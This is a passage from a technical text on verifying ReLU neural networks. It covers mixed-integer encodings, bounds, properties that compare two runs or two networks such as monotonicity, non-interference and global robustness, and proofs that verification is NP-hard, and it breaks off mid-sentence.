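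The 0/1 form requires finite bounds because no system of linear inequalities with 0/1 variables can describe a ReLU with an unlimited input. Switching d from 0 to 1 changes the constants in the inequalities but not the coefficients of z and h, so the directions in which solutions can extend forever are the same for both values of d. For a ReLU with an unlimited input, these directions would have to differ between its two states. When it is on, z and h can grow together without limit, and when it is off, z can fall without limit while h stays at 0.

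A bounded input region guarantees that finite bounds exist. The easiest way to compute them is interval arithmetic. The upper bound of a weighted sum uses each variable's upper bound where its weight is positive and its lower bound where its weight is negative. The lower bound uses the reverse. Applying ReLU to both results gives the bounds for h, which are then used to compute the next layer's bounds.

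The bounds must be valid. If u is too small, the system excludes inputs that the network accepts, and the first half of the proof fails. Suppose u = 0.7 for both units of the example network, whose sums reach 2. Then h1 and h2 cannot exceed 0.7, the system contains no output above 1.4, and the solver wrongly reports that y ≤ 1.5 always holds. Lomuscio and Maganti call only for a "sufficiently large" constant, but a user who guesses one has no proof that it is large enough.

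Bounds that are too wide do not affect the theorem, but they slow the search. MILP solvers begin by letting d take fractional values. A unit whose sum is 0 can then output up to 1 if l = −2 and u = 2, and up to 50 if l = −100 and u = 100. The solver has to eliminate these false behaviours by trying d = 0 and d = 1 separately.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how the choice of bounds affects solving on a classifier for handwritten digits. When they checked robustness at a maximum-norm radius of 0.1, the average solving time was 0.08 seconds with bounds computed for the small box around each image and 56.47 seconds with bounds computed for all possible images. The average number of subproblems rose from about 2 to about 650.

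Much of the gain comes from units that never change state within the region. If l ≥ 0, the unit is always on and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. Neither case needs d. In the robustness query from the previous section, the region is 0.2 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.8 and 0.1 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.7. There, x1 + x2 lies between 0.3 and 1.5, so the first unit is always on. Since x1 − x2 lies between −0.5 and 0.7, the second unit can change state, and it is the only one that needs a 0/1 variable. With bounds for the whole square, both units would need a 0/1 variable. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic, then compute tighter bounds, which take more computation, only for units whose state is still undetermined.

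Very large constants can also produce false counterexamples. MILP solvers use rounded arithmetic and accept values of d very close to 0 or 1 as if they were exact. If u is 1,000,000 and the solver accepts d = 0.000001 as zero, the inequality h ≤ u·d still lets h reach 1 in a unit that should be off. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem on a set of 500 collision-detection queries in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. The solver returned invalid counterexamples when it stopped at the first point that seemed to satisfy the constraints, but not when it minimised the network's output.

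### The example network in full

Take the property y ≤ 2.5 for the example network on the square. Each weighted sum lies between −2 and 2, so l = −2 and u = 2 for both units. The complete system is:

```
Inputs:        -1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1        -1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
Sums:          z1 = x1 + x2       z2 = x1 - x2
First unit:    h1 ≥ 0             h1 ≥ z1
               h1 ≤ z1 + 2(1-d1)  h1 ≤ 2·d1
Second unit:   h2 ≥ 0             h2 ≥ z2
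               h2 ≤ z2 + 2(1-d2)  h2 ≤ 2·d2
States:        d1 and d2 are 0 or 1
Output:        y = h1 + h2
Violation:     y > 2.5
```

The two 0/1 variables give four cases:

- d1 = 1, d2 = 1: the constraints give h1 ≤ z1 and h2 ≤ z2, so y ≤ z1 + z2 = 2·x1 ≤ 2.
- d1 = 1, d2 = 0: the constraints give h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 0, so y ≤ 2.
- d1 = 0, d2 = 1: the constraints give h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2, so y ≤ 2.
- d1 = 0, d2 = 0: the constraints give h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 0, so y ≤ 0.

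Each case contradicts y > 2.5, so the system has no solution and the property holds. This argument never uses h ≥ 0 or h ≥ z, because it only needs upper limits on y. A query about low outputs would need them, because otherwise the solver could set h1 to −5 and report an output the network never produces.

For the property y ≤ 1.5, only the last line changes, to y > 1.5. The counterexample (1, 0) from the first section corresponds to the solution x1 = 1, x2 = 0, z1 = z2 = 1, h1 = h2 = 1, d1 = d2 = 1 and y = 2. The values after x2 show how the network processes this input. A solver could instead return (0.8, 0.1), where y = 1.6.

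A quick way to test the encoding is to remove the violation line from the same system and fix the inputs to a point with a known output, such as (−0.5, 0.8), where y = 0.3. The solver should find a solution with y = 0.3. If someone writes h ≤ z by mistake instead of h ≥ z, this and h ≥ 0 together force every sum to be non-negative. But z2 is −1.3 at this point, so the solver reports that no solution exists. Left in place, the mistake would remove every input outside the right triangle from the search. Test points should therefore include some at which units are off.

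### Folding the property into the network

Bunel and colleagues avoid running a separate search for each alternative in a violation query. They add the property to the network as extra layers, so that the final network has a single output whose sign decides the question. The conversion works for any Boolean combination of linear output constraints:

1. Move every "not" inwards until it applies to a single inequality, and reverse that inequality. Only "and" and "or" remain.
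2. Turn each inequality into a margin, a number that is at least 0 exactly when the inequality holds. For y ≤ 2.5, the margin is 2.5 − y. It is a weighted sum plus a constant, so one unit without an activation function can compute it.
3. Replace "and" with the minimum of the margins and "or" with the maximum.

ReLU units can compute both:

- min(a, b) = b − ReLU(b − a)
- max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

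If a is smaller than b, the first formula gives b − (b − a) = a. Otherwise the ReLU outputs 0 and the result is b. The value b has to pass through the ReLU layer unchanged, which a unit without an activation function can do. If a tool allows only ReLU units in hidden layers, b can be written as ReLU(b − l) + l, where l is a lower bound for b. The input to this ReLU is never negative, so the ReLU adds no case to the search.

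As an example, take the claim 0.5 ≤ y ≤ 2.5 for the example network. Its margins are a = y − 0.5 and b = 2.5 − y, so the new output is

m = (2.5 − y) − ReLU(3 − 2·y)

At (1, 0), y is 2, the ReLU outputs 0 and m = 0.5, so this input satisfies the claim. At (−1, 0), y is 0 and m = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The negative value means this input is a counterexample, here because y is below 0.5. One search for m < 0 replaces separate searches for y < 0.5 and y > 2.5.

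Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that if the smallest value of m over the region is positive, it is the margin by which the property holds. For y ≤ 2.5 the minimum is 0.5, because the largest value of y is 2. The margin depends on how the inequality is written, since multiplying both sides by 10 also multiplies the margin by 10.

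Folding n inequalities into one adds n − 1 ReLU units, and the solver may have to split cases on them, so folding does not in itself make the problem easier. For a classifier with 100 classes, folding the 99 comparisons adds 98 units. Separate searches avoid these units and can run in parallel, but each one has to examine the original network again. Bounds sometimes reduce the number of comparisons. A rival class that scores lower than another rival throughout the region can never be the highest-scoring rival, so Tjeng and colleagues use their bounds to remove such classes before the search.

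### Strict and non-strict inequalities

The constraints for a ReLU network need no strict inequalities, since the two cases of a unit agree at z = 0, but the negated property often needs them. For example, y ≤ 2 is violated when y > 2, and LP and MILP solvers generally accept only ≤, ≥ and =. If we write y ≥ 2 instead, the solver returns a point such as (1, 0), where y is exactly 2 and the property holds.

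SMT solvers usually accept strict inequalities. With an LP or MILP solver, there are several ways around the restriction:

- **Maximise the output.** Remove the violation line, find the largest y and compare it with the threshold. In the example, the largest y is 2, which does not exceed 2, so y ≤ 2 holds. This works for any bounded region described by non-strict constraints, because a ReLU network always reaches its maximum on such a region.
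- **Add a gap variable.** If the query has several strict inequalities that must hold together, replace each p > q with p ≥ q + s, using the same new variable s in all of them. Then maximise s, with 1 as its upper limit. The original query has a solution exactly when the largest s is positive.
- **Add a tolerance.** Search for y ≥ 2.001 instead of y > 2. This is easy to do, but if the search finds nothing, it has only proved that y stays below 2.001.

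A strict property such as y < 2 causes no difficulty, because its violation is y ≥ 2. In the 2019 paper by Bunel and colleagues, properties require a margin above 0 and the verifier searches for a margin of at most 0, which is the correct negation. Their 2017 paper states its properties with ≥ but uses the same search, so an input whose margin is exactly 0 counts as a violation even though the property allows it. No false property passes as a result, but a true one can be rejected.

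The single-output form can lose information if a property mixes strict and non-strict inequalities. For example, "a ≥ 0 and b > 0" holds for a = 0, b = 1 and fails for a = 1, b = 0, but the minimum of a and b is 0 in both cases. Such a property needs separate searches for a < 0 and b ≤ 0.

A tiny rounding error can also make a solvable system appear unsolvable. Lomuscio and Maganti therefore let each weighted sum deviate slightly from its exact value and have the solver minimise the total deviation. They accept a solution if the total is at most 10^−6, or 10^−4 for problems with binary network inputs. Allowing deviations makes a false proof less likely, but the solutions may not be exact runs of the network, so one has to check them by running the network.

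### Which other layers fit

Many networks contain layers other than weighted sums and ReLU units. The reduction still works exactly if each layer consists of finitely many linear pieces. Bunel and colleagues and Tjeng and colleagues list common layers that qualify:

| Layer | How to write it | Two-case conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Weighted sums in which many weights are 0 and others are shared | None |
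| Average-pooling | A weighted sum with equal weights | None |
| Shortcut connection | Addition of values from an earlier layer | None |
| Batch normalisation at test time | Multiplication by a constant, then addition of a constant | None |
| Dropout at test time | No change, or multiplication by a constant | None |
| Leaky ReLU with slope a | a·z + (1 − a)·ReLU(z) | One per unit |
| Max-pooling over k values | A chain of k − 1 pairwise maxima | k − 1 per output |

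Batch normalisation rescales a unit's values by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. During training, both come from the current batch of examples, so the result for one example depends on the others and the layer is not linear. After training, both are constants. If the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, the layer computes (z − 3)/2. One can build this into the previous layer by halving its weights and replacing its bias b with (b − 3)/2. The exported file must contain the test-time version of the layer, or the proof will be about a different function.

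A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small slope a, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. The formula in the table uses only one ordinary ReLU unit to give z for positive z and a·z for negative z.

Max-pooling outputs the largest of several values, usually from a small window of an image. Besides the chain of pairwise maxima, Tjeng and colleagues give a form with one 0/1 variable per value. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and it marks a value that equals the maximum. Bounds on the values can rule out some candidates. For example, if the four values in a window lie in the intervals [0, 1], [2, 5], [3, 4] and [1, 2.5], the maximum is at least 3, so the first and last values can't be the largest, which leaves two candidates.

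A step function that outputs 0 for z ≤ 0 and 1 for z > 0 has two linear pieces, and Wurm's lemma covers it, so the "or" form can describe it exactly. However, for an MILP solver that accepts only non-strict inequalities, z > 0 must be relaxed to z ≥ 0, which allows both outputs at z = 0. A proof that no counterexample exists would still be valid, but a counterexample with z = 0 might be false. The reduction does not cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because finitely many linear pieces cannot describe them exactly.

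## Properties that compare two inputs or two networks

A counterexample to the property "a higher risk factor never lowers the risk score" is a pair of inputs, so the constraints must represent two runs of the network. The reduction still works because one constraint system can contain two copies of the network.

### Two copies in one system

The two-copy encoding takes four steps:

1. Write the network's constraints as in the previous section, with variables x, z, h and y.
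2. Write them again with new variables x′, z′, h′ and y′. To compare two networks, use the second network's weights here.
3. Add linear constraints that place both inputs in the region and link x to x′.
4. Add the negated claim about y and y′.

The earlier correctness proof applies to each copy separately, so every solution contains a pair of inputs that violates the property, and every such pair gives a solution.

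Two copies of a ReLU network side by side also form one larger ReLU network. Mukhopadhyay, Madhukar and Srivas (2021), in *Permutation Invariance of Deep Neural Networks with ReLUs*, build it by placing each weight matrix twice on the diagonal of a bigger matrix and filling the rest with zeros. An ordinary verifier can therefore handle the pair if it accepts linear constraints between inputs. This construction is called self-composition, and the claims about two runs are called 2-safety properties, a kind of hyperproperty (a property of sets of runs).

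| Property | Link between the inputs | Output part of the violation query |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in x_i | x_i′ ≥ x_i, all other inputs equal | y′ < y |
| Equivalence of two networks | x′ = x | y′ ≠ y |
| Independence from a secret input | All public inputs equal | y′ ≠ y |
| Counterfactual fairness | x′ is x with the protected input switched | The classes differ |
| Permutation invariance | x′ is x in another order | y′ ≠ y |
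| Global robustness | No input differs by more than ε | y and y′ differ by more than δ |

The condition y′ ≠ y splits into two cases, y′ > y and y′ < y, each with its own search. If both copies use the same network and swapping x and x′ leaves the other constraints unchanged, either search is enough.

A typical mistake is to link too many inputs. If an independence query also sets the secret inputs equal, then x′ = x, the outputs agree, and the solver reports independence for any network. One can detect this by removing the output constraints and requiring the secret inputs to differ by some fixed amount, since the solver should then find a solution if the query is correct.

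### Monotonicity

In the example network, y never falls as x1 rises. The violation query has the constraints x2′ = x2, x1′ ≥ x1 and y′ < y. Both weighted sums contain x1 with weight 1, so z1′ ≥ z1 and z2′ ≥ z2. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so h1′ ≥ h1 and h2′ ≥ h2. Therefore y′ ≥ y, which contradicts y′ < y, so the query has no solution.

A solver that goes through the activation patterns would start with 16 pairs, since each copy has four patterns. Seven pairs are impossible because a unit that is on in the first copy cannot be off in the second. The solver would have to refute each of the other nine with a linear program.

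The same claim about x2 is false. At (0, −1) the sums are −1 and 1, so y = 1. Raising x2 to 0 makes both sums 0, which lowers y to 0. The claim does hold on the upper half of the square, where x2 ≥ 0, since the formulas there are 2·x1, x1 + x2 and 0.

Wurm notes that regulation imposes monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support. Instead of running a search, one can design the network so that it must be monotone, for example by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from the risk factor to the score. The proof for x1 works because every path from x1 to the score has only non-negative weights.

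### Equivalence of two networks

Two networks are equivalent if they give the same output for every input in the region. Engineers may want to check this after compressing or retraining a network, although the new network is rarely exactly equivalent to the original. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) uses two weaker forms: ε-equivalence, which lets the outputs differ by up to ε, and top-1 equivalence, which requires only that both networks predict the same class.

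Suppose we compress the example network by changing the weights of x2 from 1 and −1 to 0.9 and −0.9. At (0, 1), the original network outputs 1 and the compressed network outputs 0.9. No input in the square gives a larger difference, so 0.1 is the smallest ε for which the networks are ε-equivalent.

The query for top-1 equivalence is longer. Ignoring ties, equivalence fails when some class c scores highest in the first network but some class d scores higher than c in the second. Ten classes give 90 ordered pairs (c, d), each with nine inequalities for the first network and one for the second.

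### Secret and protected inputs

Non-interference is a requirement from computer security that the output must not depend on the secret part of the input. For a network, this means that any two inputs with the same public part must give the same output. If x1 is public and x2 is secret in the example network, the pair (0, −1) and (0, 0) is again a counterexample. The property holds in the right triangle because y = 2·x1 there.

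Proposition 4.2 in the 2026 paper by Wurm reduces non-interference to equivalence. The trick is to give two networks a common, longer input that contains the public part p once and the secret part twice, as s and s′:

- N1(p, s, s′) = N(p, s), which ignores s′
- N2(p, s, s′) = N(p, s′), which ignores s

N1 and N2 are copies of N with some input connections rerouted. They are equivalent exactly when changing the secret never changes N's output. In the example, N1 = ReLU(x1 + s) + ReLU(x1 − s), and N2 is the same formula with s′ in place of s. They differ at x1 = 0, s = −1, s′ = 0, where N1 gives 1 and N2 gives 0. Building the two copies takes linear time, and an unmodified equivalence checker can then decide non-interference.

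Counterfactual fairness, in the form Wurm uses, is a weaker requirement that a classifier choose the same class after one specific change to a protected input. For an attribute t coded as 0 or 1, the change is t′ = 1 − t. It is safer to fix t at 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, because if the query only requires 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, a solver might return an invalid value such as t = 0.3. If other inputs really change with the attribute, as height does with sex, the query must also include equations for them.

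A network can pass a switching test and still depend on the attribute. For example, the change x2′ = −x2 swaps the example network's two sums, so y stays the same for every input even though it depends on x2. A switching test therefore suits an attribute with two values, but not one with more than two, such as age.

### Reordered inputs

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues give the example of a network that takes the four hands in a game of bridge as input and decides which team can bid game. Exchanging the hands of two partners should not change the decision. Their definition also allows the outputs to change places, which covers collision avoidance, where an intruder on the left should lead to a right turn and an intruder on the right to a left turn. The reordered outputs may differ from the expected ones by at most a tolerance M.

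Bollig defines permutation invariance as the requirement that reordering the inputs never changes the output. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders, but two queries are enough if the input region is symmetric. One query checks swapping the first two inputs, and the other checks shifting all inputs cyclically by one place. Every reordering is a combination of these two moves, so if neither changes the output, no reordering does. If the property allows a tolerance, the two queries give a weaker guarantee, because the permitted deviations can add up from move to move.

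### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Local robustness fixes one input and varies the other, while global robustness lets both range over the whole region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a network (ε, δ)-globally robust if any two inputs that differ by at most ε in every coordinate give outputs that differ by at most δ. The paper mentions adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should not lead to drastically different control actions.

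The example network is (0.1, 0.2)-globally robust because none of its four formulas changes by more than 0.2 when each input moves by at most 0.1. This bound holds even if the line between two inputs crosses several triangles, since the same limit on the rate of change applies in each one. Individual fairness, which requires that similar people receive similar scores, has the same form.

The analogous claim for the class a network assigns, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, is almost always false. If one input is in class 1 and another is in class 2, then on any path between them made of steps no longer than ε, the class changes at some step. The inputs before and after that step form a counterexample. Every classifier that uses two classes on a connected region fails in this way, however well trained it is.

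Usable versions therefore exempt inputs about which the classifier is unsure. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) presents the first automated method for such properties. It runs two copies in Marabou, an existing verifier, and approximates softmax, which supplies the confidence. To stay within linear constraints, one can require a margin m between the scores instead. There are two versions, here for class 1 in a two-class problem:

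- **Asymmetric:** if y1 − y2 ≥ m at one input, class 1 also wins at every input within ε.
- **Symmetric:** if y1 − y2 ≥ m at one input, no input within ε has y2 − y1 ≥ m.

In the example classifier, y1 − y2 changes by at most 0.2 when ε = 0.1. The asymmetric version therefore holds for any margin m above 0.2, and the symmetric one for any m above 0.1. At m = 0.15, only the symmetric version holds. The asymmetric version fails because the input (0.5, 0.075) has a margin of 0.15 for class 1, while (0.5, −0.025) belongs to class 2. This pair doesn't violate the symmetric version because the second input has a margin of only 0.05.

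Athavale, Teuber and colleagues introduced the symmetric version in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) after their experiments indicated that the asymmetric one can fail even for networks that seem secure. This weaker guarantee makes sense if somebody inspects low-confidence predictions by hand. If the system acts on every prediction, a small change to a confidently classified input can still change the action.

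### Sums of absolute differences

Some properties define distance as the sum of the absolute differences |x_i − x_i′|. A bound on this sum is easy to encode as a premise, because it needs only the extra variables d_i from the section on writing properties.

The same encoding fails in the conclusion. If the conclusion is that the summed difference between two runs' outputs is at most δ, the violation query requires a sum greater than δ, and oversized d_i could satisfy that constraint even for identical runs.

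The query instead needs a sign s_i, either 1 or −1, for each coordinate:

s_1·(y_1 − y_1′) + ... + s_n·(y_n − y_n′) > δ

For any choice of signs, the signed sum of the differences is at most the sum of their absolute values, so every solution is a real violation. The two sums are equal when the signs make every term non-negative, so every violation is a solution for at least one choice of signs. But n coordinates have 2^n sign choices, or 1,024 for ten outputs. The maximum norm needs only 20 alternatives for ten outputs, because a violation only requires one coordinate to differ by more than δ in one direction.

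An SMT or MILP solver can avoid listing the alternatives by treating each sign as one more case distinction, or the network can compute |a| as ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Either way, the added work is similar to that of extra units, which is small for ten outputs but not for the pixels of an image. The conclusion can involve pixels, as in a privacy property that Wurm studies, where all inputs with outputs in a given range lie close together, so that the output reveals the input.

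### What the second copy costs

For an ACAS Xu network, the second copy only doubles the number of variables, from 610 to 1,220, and the number of two-case conditions, from 300 to 600, but it squares the number of activation patterns, from 2^300 to 2^600. According to *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023), checking global robustness was infeasible with the verifiers of 2017. It has since become feasible, possibly because trained networks use only a small part of the available patterns.

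The copies are also closely related, and a solver that bounds each one separately loses this information. For global robustness of the example network with ε = 0.1, separate interval bounds put both y and y′ between 0 and 4, so they only show that the difference is at most 4. Even the exact output range, 0 to 2, gives only a bound of 2.

Differential verification tracks the differences themselves. Write Δv for v − v′. Three rules carry the differences through a network:

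- At the input, each Δx_i lies between −ε and ε.
- At a weighted sum, Δz is the same weighted sum of the previous differences. The biases cancel.
- At a ReLU, Δh lies between 0 and Δz, because ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference.

In the example, Δz1 and Δz2 lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so Δh1 and Δh2 do too, and Δy lies between −0.4 and 0.4. Keeping the formulas instead of only the intervals gives a tighter upper bound on Δy. For Δz between −0.2 and 0.2, the third rule implies the linear bound Δh ≤ 0.5·Δz + 0.1. Adding this bound for both units gives Δy ≤ 0.5·(Δz1 + Δz2) + 0.2. Since Δz1 + Δz2 = 2·Δx1, Δy ≤ Δx1 + 0.2 ≤ 0.3.

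The remaining gap to the true value, 0.2, closes after splitting on the signs of Δz1 and Δz2:

| Δz1 | Δz2 | Upper bound on Δy | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | Δz1 + Δz2 = 2·Δx1 | 0.2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | Δz1 = Δx1 + Δx2 | 0.2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | Δz2 = Δx1 − Δx2 | 0.2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four cases are enough to prove the exact bound without fixing the state of any unit, whereas there are up to 16 pairs of activation patterns. Swapping the two copies gives the lower bound.

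Fukuda and colleagues build their verifier, SABRE, on this kind of split. They tested it on 817 problems with ACAS Xu networks and classifiers of digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It solved more problems, and in less time, than methods that split on the states of individual units. However, the method is incomplete. When both units are off in both copies, Δy is 0, but the three rules still allow 0.2. Bounds on the individual copies can rule out some of these false differences, and running the network on both inputs exposes a false counterexample, but SABRE may still fail to reach a verdict.

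The largest published gain in network size comes from TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues. It describes each copy of the network, and the difference between the copies, by zonotopes, which are boxes transformed by a linear map. Zonotopes represent weighted sums exactly, so only unstable ReLU units introduce error. The tool's four case studies include a particle classifier used at CERN and a network that recognises human activity from wearable sensors. The previous best method for confidence-based global robustness handled 15 ReLU units, while TwoSafe handles networks with 500 units in a layer or with six layers of 50, and up to 561 inputs. Six layers of 50 match the hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, but verifiers for local robustness already handle thousands of units.

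Symmetry can also reduce the number of cases. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues group units whose inputs always have the same sign into "tie classes" and split cases once per class. If the link in the example network is x2′ = −x2, then z1′ = z2 and z2′ = z1, so the four units in the two copies form two tie classes. This leaves four cases instead of 16.

Sometimes a second copy of the network is unnecessary. Urban, in *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, splits the input space into pieces and, within each piece, lets the input that should not matter take any value. If the network chooses a single class throughout a piece, that input has no influence there, so only the other pieces need a comparison between runs. On a toy landing-advice network with 12 ReLU units and pieces of width 1, plain interval bounds were enough to analyse 46.9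 per cent of the input space, and the most precise bounds were enough for 90.6 per cent. With pieces of width 0.5, the most precise bounds were enough for the whole space, and the analysis took about two seconds.

### When exact independence is too strict

Wurm objects that exact non-interference is the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will learn some dependence on it and fail the test, typically by a margin too small to matter. A verdict of "violated" therefore does not show whether the dependence is harmful.

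The objection is right about exact equality, but several weaker requirements stay within the reduction:

- **A tolerance.** Inputs with the same public part must give outputs within δ of each other. The violation query replaces y′ ≠ y with y′ > y + δ or y′ < y − δ.
- **The decision only.** The score may change but the class may not. Urban treats this as a case of abstract non-interference, which compares chosen features of the inputs and outputs instead of their exact values.
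- **Confident decisions only.** The class may change if the margin is below m in one or both runs.
- **A smaller change.** The secret may vary only within a given distance, as in global robustness.

When the property allows a tolerance δ, maximising y′ − y is more informative than testing one value of δ. In the example network the maximum is 1, attained by the inputs (0, 0) and (0, −1), so x2 strongly affects the output. A maximum of 0.001 would also violate exact independence, but most users could ignore a difference that small.

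Wurm proposes a different replacement, output indistinguishability, which compares the sets of outputs for two populations and combines "for all" with "there exists". Wurm leaves open whether a requirement between non-interference and output indistinguishability exists that is meaningful for trained models and no harder to check than non-interference. The tolerance version is a natural candidate because it needs only "for all" and implies output indistinguishability whenever every member of each population has a counterpart in the other with the same public inputs. To be meaningful, it needs a δ that separates harmless dependence from harmful dependence, which the constraints cannot determine.

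## How hard the constraint problem is in the worst case

A network with k ReLU units has up to 2^k activation patterns. Solvers skip most of them on many problems, but almost certainly no method can avoid exponential work on every problem.

### NP, co-NP and completeness

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the time needed to answer them grows with input size. The class P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a linear program has a solution. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness, which is extra data that lets an algorithm confirm the answer in polynomial time. For example, a completed grid is a witness that a Sudoku puzzle has a solution. For questions in co-NP, every "no" has a short witness.

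Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP, as shown below. The property holds exactly when there is no counterexample, so deciding whether it holds is in co-NP.

A question is NP-hard if every question in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete question would give one for every question in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this. Co-NP-completeness is defined in the same way, with co-NP in place of NP.

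Violation queries for ReLU networks are NP-complete, and Bollig derives from this that the universal properties are co-NP-complete. A false property therefore always has a short refutation, but if NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, the proofs of some true properties must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the query, whichever solver produces them.

### Why a violation query is in NP

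The witness is an activation pattern, one bit per ReLU unit. Checking it takes two steps:

1. Replace each unit's two-case condition with the case that the pattern names.
2. Solve the resulting linear program.

By the correctness proof given earlier, some pattern passes this check exactly when a counterexample exists. For the false property y ≤ 1.5 in the example network, the witness is the pattern "on, on", and the linear program finds an input with 2·x1 > 1.5. For an ACAS Xu network, the witness has 300 bits. If the violation query contains an "or", the witness also includes which alternative holds.

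Textbooks call this method "guess and check". The definition of NP requires only that checking a correct guess is fast, not finding one.

The counterexample itself seems a more natural witness, since one can check it by running the network. But a witness must be short, and inputs are real numbers, so every counterexample might need too many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, rule this out using the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program. Every false property therefore has a counterexample short enough to serve as a witness.

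### Why it is NP-hard

The hardness proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into violation queries. A 3-SAT formula has variables that are true or false, and joins clauses with "and". Each clause joins three literals with "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of truth values makes every clause true. An example with four variables and three clauses is:

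(X1 or X2 or X3) and (not X1 or X2 or not X3) and (not X2 or X3 or X4)

The network has one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A literal X becomes r = x, and "not X" becomes r = 1 − x. Each clause then becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3)

If all three literals are false, the ReLU receives 1 and the clause outputs 0. If at least one is true, the ReLU receives 0 or less and the clause outputs 1. The second clause of the formula has r1 = 1 − x1, r2 = x2 and r3 = 1 − x3:

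| x1, x2, x3 | r1, r2, r3 | Input to the ReLU | Clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The last row shows a problem. With every input at 0.5, every literal is 0.5 and every clause outputs 1, so all formulas would appear satisfiable. The query must restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, but linear constraints on the inputs cannot do this, because a polyhedron that contains 0 and 1 also contains 0.5. The proof therefore adds a second small component for each input r:

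ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − r) − 0.5

This equals the distance from r to 0.5, minus 0.5. It is 0 only at r = 0 and r = 1. At r = 0.5, for example, it is −0.5.

The violation query requires all these components to output 0 and the clause outputs to add up to the number of clauses. In the example, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) satisfies the query because X2 makes the first two clauses true and X4 makes the third true. In general, the solutions of the query are exactly the assignments that satisfy the formula. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only 2n + m ReLU units, which is 11 in the example. A verifier that answered every query in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

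### The flaws in the first proof

*Reluplex* claimed NP-completeness in 2017. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the claim but found gaps in both halves of its proof. The proof of membership in NP guessed an input and ran the network on it, without showing that a short enough input exists. In their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange guessed the activation pattern instead, which makes that step unnecessary. In the 2022 version, they also proved the missing bound on the input's size.

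The hardness half of the proof used the component ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small number ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to restrict inputs between 0 and 1 to values within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange point out that every x between 0 and 1 meets the requirement. For example, if ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLU units receive −0.4 and the output is 0. They replaced the component with the one described above.

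The extended version of *Reluplex* repaired the hardness half of the proof in a different way but left the gap in the membership half. A separate proof by Ruan and colleagues treated every negative number as "false". This fails once numbers are added, since −1 and −3 both count as false, but adding 2 makes the first positive and leaves the second negative. These flaws do not affect the solver's verdicts, which do not depend on the complexity proof.

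### How simple a network can be

One might hope that the hardness comes from depth, or from unusual weights. Sälzer and Lange show that neither is necessary.

A single hidden layer and a single output are enough. Their construction adds up the distances of all inputs from 0.5 and subtracts a penalty, ReLU(1 − r1 − r2 − r3), for every false clause. With n inputs between 0 and 1, the output y cannot exceed n/2. It reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every penalty is 0, which means the inputs satisfy the formula. For the formula above, the property "y < 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1" is false, because y = 2 at (0, 1, 0, 1).

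This construction also shows that local robustness is hard. Inputs between 0 and 1 form a maximum-norm ball of radius 0.5 around the point where every input is 0.5. Suppose a classifier gives class 1 the score y and class 2 the constant score n/2. The classifier predicts class 2 at the centre of the ball, and if ties count as failures, it is robust at radius 0.5 exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

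For any positive rational numbers c and d, the problem stays NP-hard even when every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. Compressing a network until its weights are only −1, 0 and 1 therefore does not guarantee fast verification. The proof uses networks with eight layers and many outputs, so it does not show that the problem stays hard for networks with both one hidden layer and only three weight values. If the query may contain constraints that link several variables, the problem is NP-hard even with only two weight values, −c and c.

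The problem also remains hard under a third restriction, where each ReLU unit receives only one input with a non-zero weight, provided that the network may also contain units without an activation function. The proof uses ReLU units only to force each input to be 0 or 1, and represents the clauses with weighted sums.

### Properties of two runs and extracted rules

Because two copies of a ReLU network form one larger ReLU network, the two-copy properties also belong to co-NP. For several of them, Wurm proves that they are co-NP-complete. The proofs share a network g that is built from a 3-SAT formula and whose output lies between 0 and 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g outputs 0 everywhere. If it is satisfiable, g outputs 1 on some inputs and 0 on others. Each property then becomes a test of whether g is always 0:

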